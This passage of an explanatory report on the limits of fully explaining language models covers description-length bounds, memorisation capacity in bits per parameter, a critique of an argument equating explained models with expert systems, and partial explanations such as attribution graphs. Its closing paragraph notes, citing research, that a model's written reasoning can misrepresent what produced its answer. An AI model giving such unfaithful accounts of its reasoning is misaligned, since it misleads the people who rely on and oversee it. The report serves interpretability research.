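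A reader with an encyclopaedia is somewhere in between. Suppose the encyclopaedia contains all million facts and the system gets 1% of them wrong, with no pattern to its mistakes. The explanation can refer to the encyclopaedia and list only the mistakes. Identifying which 10,000 questions the system gets wrong takes about 81,000 bits, and giving its wrong answers takes another 200,000, so the list fills about 12 pages. The explanation has to cover what the reader can't look up, including the system's errors and any facts it learned from sources the reader doesn't have.

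### Do trained models resemble random functions?

The theorem leaves open how much patternless information language models need. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment in practice. If a short program could produce the correct outputs, the quadrilemma would not be a problem. They suspect no such program exists, because text generation did not work well until very large models arrived, but they call this a hypothesis.

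A language model can't resemble a random function over its whole range of inputs. A typical yes-or-no function of the 10^4,699 possible 1,000-token texts takes about 10^4,699 bits to describe. The weights of a model with seven billion 16-bit parameters describe its behaviour completely in 112 billion bits.

Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, argue that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, that this suits the problems people want to solve, and that incompressible sequences are extremely uncommon in practice. In their experiments, language models were more likely to generate sequences with short descriptions, even before training. Delétang and colleagues later used language models to compress text, which works only because text has patterns that a model can predict.

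A model's behaviour can be much simpler than a random function and still need an explanation too long to read. It may combine general patterns, such as grammar, with a large store of facts that follow no pattern. Rao suggested that complex systems might behave like random functions in certain regions of their inputs. Questions about arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, could be such a region, because a birthday can't be worked out from the spelling of a person's name.

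### How much networks memorise

Researchers can measure how much patternless information a network is able to store by training it on random data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence contains 704 bits of information. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to encode the sequences with the network's help, and counted the saving as memorised. As they added more sequences, the total rose until it reached a limit, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. (Parameters are the learned numbers that this report has mostly called weights.)

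Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average amount of data stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the extra bits therefore did not store data, which is another reason not to treat the size of a weight file as a description length.

Suzuki and Wang's two-part message can be applied to these measurements, though neither paper does so. A faithful explanation of the network, plus the code for the training data, is a complete description of the data. If the data are incompressible, the explanation must contain at least about as many bits as the network memorised. One of Morris and colleagues' networks had 6.86 million parameters and memorised about 25 million bits. Its shortest faithful explanation should therefore fill at least 1,000 pages, while its weights at 16 bits each would fill about 4,600.

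This assumes that the data are truly random. Computers usually generate such data with a short program that starts from a number called a seed. Someone who knew the seed and the exact training procedure could describe the whole network in a few pages of code, although a reader would have to repeat the training to predict what the network does. This method doesn't give a shorter description of a real language model, because the description would have to include the training data, which are longer than the weights. Morris and colleagues cite a model with eight billion parameters that takes up about 32 gigabytes, while its training text takes up about seven terabytes.

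Other measurements differ, partly because they use different kinds of data and amounts of training. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used invented facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter after the networks had seen each fact 1,000 times. Rounding the weights to eight bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to four bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for transformers that learned random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. On one language model, the adapter stored at least 2 bits per added parameter.

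In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to recall random facts with the same form as "Paris is the capital of France". They looked for the smallest width (how many numbers a network uses to represent each token) at which a network could recall a whole set without a mistake. The number of facts a network could store grew exponentially with its width, which seems at first to break the pattern above. They suggest that language models may have much greater capacity than earlier estimates indicated.

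Basareh and colleagues' largest set had 49,920 facts, each with one of 16,640 possible answers, which makes about 700,000 bits. The network had only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which lists the numbers that represent each token. Even at 32 bits each, those parameters could hold fewer than 150,000 bits. By the counting bound, most of the information therefore had to be in the embedding table, which contained 99% of the network's parameters. When the researchers count all the parameters, they get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest sets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

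Basareh and colleagues also found that structured facts took less room. In one collection, every relation worked both ways, like "is a sibling of", so half the facts followed from the other half. For sets of 360 facts or more, networks could memorise this collection with a smaller width than they needed for random facts. This advantage appeared only after the researchers had thoroughly tuned the training settings. A network may therefore fail to use a pattern that exists, and a description of its behaviour could be longer than the task requires.

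### From capacity to real language models

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. If these all encoded independent facts that affected its answers, a faithful explanation would fill about 1,750 thick books, which would take about three and a half years to read nonstop. Even a model of this size may be too small to store everything people have recorded. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters. Basareh and colleagues think such estimates are too high because the networks were not trained for long enough.

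But capacity is how much a network can hold, and a real language model need not fill it with patternless facts. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on ordinary web text, the networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text, they memorised less about each passage and relied more on patterns that many passages share. Given enough data, a network completed passages from its training text about as often as passages it had never seen. Its successes on the training text therefore came from general patterns, although those patterns may need a long description.

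Much of what a model stores may already be available to the explanation's readers. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. An explanation can refer to those sources wherever the model's answers agree with them. It must still describe at length whatever the model has learned that nobody has written down in a usable form, including the model's mistakes. None of these measurements shows how large that remainder is.

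### Would a fully explained language model be an expert system?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a different argument, which doesn't use description length. Suppose a language model could be fully explained by human-readable rules that describe its behaviour on every input. Cheng argues that these rules would be equivalent to an expert system. But decades of experience have shown that expert systems are weaker than language models, so no such rules can exist. Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

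The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. In the broad sense, an expert system is any set of readable rules, and people have tried far too few of these to show that all of them are weak. The narrow sense covers only the systems that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists. Those systems were weak, but a full explanation of a language model needn't resemble them. Researchers might instead extract the rules from a trained network, and the result might be far longer than anything those engineers wrote.

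The history is still evidence that such rules are hard to find. For decades, capable people tried to write down what experts know, but the results worked only in narrow domains. This makes it less likely that a short set of rules exists and is easy to discover. Suzuki and Wang's argument from the history of text generation likewise makes a short description less likely without ruling one out.

Cheng also argues that the obstacle is the kind of explanation rather than its length. Cheng uses the example of Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese parable, whose best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the width of the gap between the bones, the force he applies and many other variables. Each of these affects the best choice of the others. Cheng first grants that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case, even if nobody could write it in practice. Later, though, Cheng claims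 that no number of discrete rules can describe variables that depend on one another continuously.

That claim fails for language models because they run on digital computers, which follow discrete instructions and store every weight with a limited number of digits. As Suzuki and Wang point out, the source code and weights of a published model already describe its behaviour completely. People can't understand that description because it is too long and has no obvious organisation.

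Mutual dependence does not always make a description long either. Each planet affects the motion of every other planet, and Newton's law of gravity describes all of these effects in one line. In Nim, the right move in one heap depends on the sizes of all the others, yet the binary rule for finding it fits on a page.

Even if no set of readable rules could describe everything a language model does, its valuable capabilities might still be explainable. The contradiction would show only that the rules miss something. In the example with a million facts, the incompressible part is a list of facts, each of which anyone can understand. A model's ability to add numbers may be useful and still have a short explanation.

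### Explaining part of a model

Suzuki and Wang conclude that research should aim to explain the behaviour that matters for a system's use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. Cheng also sees value in partial explanations that reduce the most dangerous blind spots. But the theorem applies only to completely faithful explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave limits on nearly faithful ones to future work.

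An explanation of the million facts that may be wrong about 10% of them still needs about 17.5 million bits, according to the formula for explanations with errors. That is only an eighth shorter than an explanation with no errors. The same allowance saves nearly half the length for a typical yes-or-no function, because half of all guesses are right. A guess at a 20-bit fact is almost never right, so an explanation has to state nearly every fact it gets right.

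Narrowing the subject helps much more. If a reader cares about only 1,000 of the facts, 20,000 bits are enough, which is less than a page. An explanation can also describe how the model finds an answer without stating the answer. "It looks up a stored fact about the person named in the question" might be true of all million questions. That sentence doesn't let anyone predict an answer, but it could help an engineer work out why the model confuses two people with the same name.

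Anthropic's attribution graphs are partial explanations of this kind for large language models. Each is a diagram of how features inside a model influenced one another as it produced a particular output. Researchers calculate the graphs using a more readable network that approximates the original. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is a rough guide to how often the method worked, since the researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and it doesn't measure what share of the model's behaviour the graphs explain.

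Language models can also write out reasons for their answers, which are much easier to read than a graph. But Suzuki and Wang cite research showing that this written reasoning can misrepresent what led to the answer. Readers therefore need an independent way to check it before relying on it, such as changing a detail that the explanation treats as irrelevant and seeing whether the answer changes.
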